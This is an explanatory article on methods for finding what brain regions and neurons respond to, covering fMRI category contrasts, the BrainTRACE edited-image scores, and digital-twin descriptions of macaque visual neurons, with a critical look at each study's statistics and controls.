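Neuroscientists face the same problem when a brain area responds to a photo of a dog on grass, because the area could be responding to the dog or the grass. To study people's brains, they often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing many nerve cells. Processing the scans gives one number per voxel for each image the person saw, so an experimenter can study a voxel, or a group of voxels, much like a unit.

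### Subtracting one category from another

The classic experiment is a category contrast, which compares responses to two kinds of picture. In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) showed 15 people faces and common objects. In 12 of the participants, an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces. Faces differ from objects in many ways, so the researchers ran further comparisons with five people. In all five, the area also responded more strongly to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more strongly to faces than to houses.

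The result can depend on the control pictures. *Properties of face localizer activations and their application* found the face area on both sides of the brain when comparing faces with houses or landscapes, but only on the right when comparing faces with mixed objects. This may be because mixed objects vary more in shape and use than faces do.

Early brain-mapping studies applied the same subtraction to mental tasks. Experimenters measured brain activity during a task with and without an added step, and attributed the difference to that step. Friston and colleagues objected in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) that this assumes "pure insertion", meaning that adding a step doesn't change the others.

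Suppose an area's response rises by 1 when people recognise an object, by 0 when they retrieve a name without recognising an object, and by 4 when they do both. Subtracting the first response from the last gives 3, but this difference depends on both steps happening together, so it isn't the area's response to name retrieval alone. These numbers are invented, but Friston and colleagues found an effect of this form in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

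They recommend a factorial design, which tests each step with and without the other and so reveals the interaction, as the fourth fox caption does. In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price wrote that their unit had used at least two factors in every design for nearly a decade.

Editing an image avoids part of the objection, because the person's task stays the same and only the picture changes. But the effect of the edit can still depend on the task and the rest of the scene. Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, point out that how much more strongly a brain area responds to faces than to objects may vary with the task. They advise including the face comparison as a factor in the main experiment instead of running it separately.

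### How BrainTRACE makes and scores its edits

*From Activation to Specificity*, from May 2026, introduces BrainTRACE, a system that looks for groups of voxels that respond to a concept and tests them on edited images. Rott Shaham, the first author of the MAIA paper, is among its authors. For each concept, the system works as follows:

1. A language model writes prompts for the concept, and FLUX.2 generates 200 positive images for finding voxels and 100 for testing them.
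2. The language model proposes ten related concepts, and FLUX.2 generates images of them without the target concept.
3. For 50 positive images from the first set and 20 from the second, the language model writes ten edits that remove or replace the concept but keep the scene. For "text", an edit might keep a sign and its background but replace the words with shapes.
4. A vision-language model checks whether the concept is present in each image, and the system discards images that fail.
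5. An encoding model, which predicts a person's fMRI responses from an image, estimates the response of each voxel.
6. The system ranks the voxels and takes the top ones, usually 100, as the region for the concept.

The check in step 4 covers only the concept, so an edit that also darkened the street would pass.

The edit score compares each positive image with whichever of its edits gets the highest response:

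S_edit = (1/N) · Σ_i [a(x_i) − max_k a(x_i,k)]

Here a is the response of a voxel or region, x_i is one of N positive images, and x_i,k is its k-th edit. Responses are measured in standard deviations of each voxel's responses to real photographs. Suppose the response to a picture of a rabbit is 1.8, and replacing the rabbit with a cat, a bear or an empty seat gives 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4, respectively. The score for that picture is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. Subtracting the average of the three edits would give 0.87 and hide the strong response to the cat.

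Using the highest response makes the test strict. If one edit fails and leaves the rabbit in place, the score falls towards zero. A region whose response didn't depend on the edits would probably score below zero, because the highest of several noisy values tends to exceed a single one.

The score lacks a control for the effects of editing itself, such as an edit that changes something else in the same picture.

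Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, use a control of this kind. They describe images with 1,000 learned visual patterns, strengthen the patterns most closely linked to face areas, and generate the altered picture. The average relative change in the predicted response of face areas was 0.81, compared with 0.24 when they strengthened randomly chosen patterns in the same images. Some of the effect may therefore come simply from altering the picture. However, the researchers used the same model to choose the face patterns and to predict the responses, which favours a large difference. They also removed and moved faces, but they report changes in response only for additions.

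### Fewer regions that fail

BrainTRACE's second score is the mean response to the positive images minus the mean of the ten highest responses to related images. The specificity score is the average of the two scores, and a region fails if its specificity score is negative on the images held back for testing.

For 260 concepts in one person, the researchers compared BrainTRACE with MindSimulator, an earlier method that finds photographs of a concept and selects the voxels with the highest predicted responses to them. The share of regions that failed dropped from 73.4% to 23%. But BrainTRACE reports no region if the specificity score is already negative on the first set of images, and the published percentages seem to count all concepts:

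| Outcome | MindSimulator | BrainTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a region that passes | 26.6% | 38.7% |
| Reports a region that fails | 73.4% | 23% |
| Reports no region | 0% | 38.3% |

If so, about 37% of the regions BrainTRACE reports fail (23/61.7). That is still half of MindSimulator's failure rate, and BrainTRACE also finds more regions that pass.

The researchers call the failures false positives and conclude that most of MindSimulator's regions respond to something that only accompanies the concept, but the test is too strict to show that. Each concept has roughly 90 related images, and if the responses to them follow a bell curve, the ten highest average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A region could respond more to hands than to nearly all the related images and still get a negative score on this half of the test.

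A second comparison covers four people and the 50 concepts on which each method did best. Maximum activation selects the voxels with the highest predicted responses to the generated positive images:

| Method | Response to the concept | Related-image score | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation | 2.76 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| MindSimulator | 1.89 | −0.44 | 0.23 |
| MindSimulator, with photographs checked | 2.13 | −0.26 | 0.38 |
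| BrainTRACE | 2.05 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

For BrainTRACE's regions, even the least effective edit lowers the predicted response by about one standard deviation on average. Maximum activation gives the strongest responses to the concept, but its edit score is less than half of BrainTRACE's.

The edit scores are positive for every method, including MindSimulator, whose related-image score is well below zero. So the related images probably cause more of the failures than the edits do. This makes sense because the edits keep most of the original scene, while the related images give many more chances to find something else that activates the region.

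In one of the failures, MindSimulator had presented a region for surfing, but the region's predicted response stayed high for related images and for edits without surfing. The researchers suggest that the region responds to water, people or body pose. To find out which, an experimenter could edit the surfing image in two ways. One edit would put the surfer on a skateboard in a car park, which keeps the person and the pose but removes the water. The other would remove the surfer and keep the wave.

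### Predictions and measurements

No one's brain was scanned while they viewed the edited images, so every edit score is an encoding model's prediction. The model learned from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed about 10,000 photographs. If nearly every surfer in those photographs is on a wave, the model has little evidence for whether a brain area responds to surfers or to waves. Editing out the surfer then shows what the model learned, which may differ from how the brain responds.

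The researchers dropped voxels whose predicted and measured responses had a correlation below 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in the measurements, though some of the rest is scanner noise.

BrainTRACE also selects voxels using the same kind of score it uses to evaluate them. Testing on held-out images guards against voxels that scored well by chance on the first set, but both sets come from the same generator, editor and encoding model. When the researchers ranked voxels by edit score alone, the edit score on the test images rose to 1.42, so a high edit score is partly a result of selecting for it.

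Measured responses provide a more independent check. The researchers searched the dataset for photographs of each concept and of related concepts, and computed the related-image score from the recorded fMRI. BrainTRACE scored 0.71, compared with 0.27 for MindSimulator and 0.41 for the version with checked photographs. However, BrainTRACE's ranking also uses measured responses to other related photographs. Without them, its score falls to 0.45. Simply choosing the voxels with the highest measured responses to the concept gives 0.54. Much of BrainTRACE's advantage here therefore seems to come from the measured data rather than the edits.

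The researchers also tested whether each region scored higher for its own concept than for unrelated ones. Of 260 regions, 101 passed at the 0.05 level on the edit score, 173 on the generated related images, and only 47 on the measured related images. About 13 would pass each test by chance. The count of 47 may be low partly because the dataset has very few usable photographs of some concepts, though it has nearly 200 of others. When a concept has too few, BrainTRACE proposes images for a new scanning session.

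Another check compares the top 100 voxels for four broad categories with areas identified in earlier scans. The match was 99% for bodies and words, 90% for faces and 74% for places. The system therefore finds known areas, but maximum activation might find them just as well, and the researchers give no corresponding figures for it. The check also provides little evidence about narrower concepts such as surfing.

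BrainTRACE does badly on broad properties such as sky, reflection and lighting contrast. Its supposedly sky-free pictures often show plenty of sky, and pictures meant to have no reflections include water or glass. The vision-language model should have rejected these images but didn't. The researchers count such cases as false positives, but a region that does respond to sky would also fail the test if the comparison images contained sky. Until someone replaces the faulty images, these results don't show whether the regions respond to the properties being tested.

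### Descriptions of single neurons in monkeys

fMRI can't show what a single nerve cell responds to, but electrodes can. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, describe neurons from two areas of the macaque brain: V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and V4, a middle stage. They use generated images to test the descriptions but don't edit them into pairs.

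The researchers use recordings of neurons in monkeys viewing natural images to build a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network that predicts the neuron's response to any image. The twin ranks 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by predicted response, and Gemini 3.0 Pro turns captions of the top 15 into a description of what activates the neuron. One V4 neuron, for example, seems to respond to glossy, round, eye-like shapes. Gemini also writes a description for the bottom 15 if the neuron has enough baseline activity to suppress.

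To test a description, Gemini writes 15 prompts from it and Imagen 4.0 generates the pictures. A program rotates, shifts and rescales each one to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. The table shows how often a neuron's best picture reached the top or bottom 5% of its predicted responses to the ImageNet photographs. The control gives random photographs the same rotations and shifts:

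| Area and description | Target | From the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activating | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The control may be too easy to beat. At least one of 15 random photographs would land in the top 5% for about 54% of neurons, even without any rotation. The control figures are far lower, so they probably don't come from the best of 15. The activating descriptions still do very well against 54%, but the suppressing ones for V1 hardly beat chance. They look better on the stricter target of the bottom 1%, which they reached for 47.8% of neurons, compared with about 14% for the best of 15 random photographs.

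Lad and colleagues suggest the features that suppress V1 neurons may be hard to put into words. These neurons respond to properties such as the exact angle of an edge, which text-to-image models may render only roughly.

Like CoSy's comparison with ordinary photographs, this test can't show which part of a description the neuron responds to. The eye-like pictures have a round shape, a glossy surface, a bright highlight and a textured background. Painting out only the highlight would show whether the neuron still responds without it.

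The monkeys never saw the generated pictures either. The researchers used the recordings to train the digital twins and test their accuracy, but they chose the top photographs using the twins' predictions, and every response in the table is also a prediction. They kept only neurons whose predicted responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4 with the recorded ones. That was 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but 52% in V4, so the 96.1% for V4 amounts to about half of the neurons recorded there.

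ImageNet may also make the results look better than they are. It supplied the ranked photographs and the training images for part of the V4 twin, and Lad and colleagues say the training data for Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with it. The random photographs go through the same twins, so this can't explain the whole gap, but the descriptions might do worse on drawings or scientific images. The researchers call recording from the animals themselves an essential next step. The twins could first screen thousands of edited pairs, so a monkey would need to see only the few on which competing descriptions disagree.
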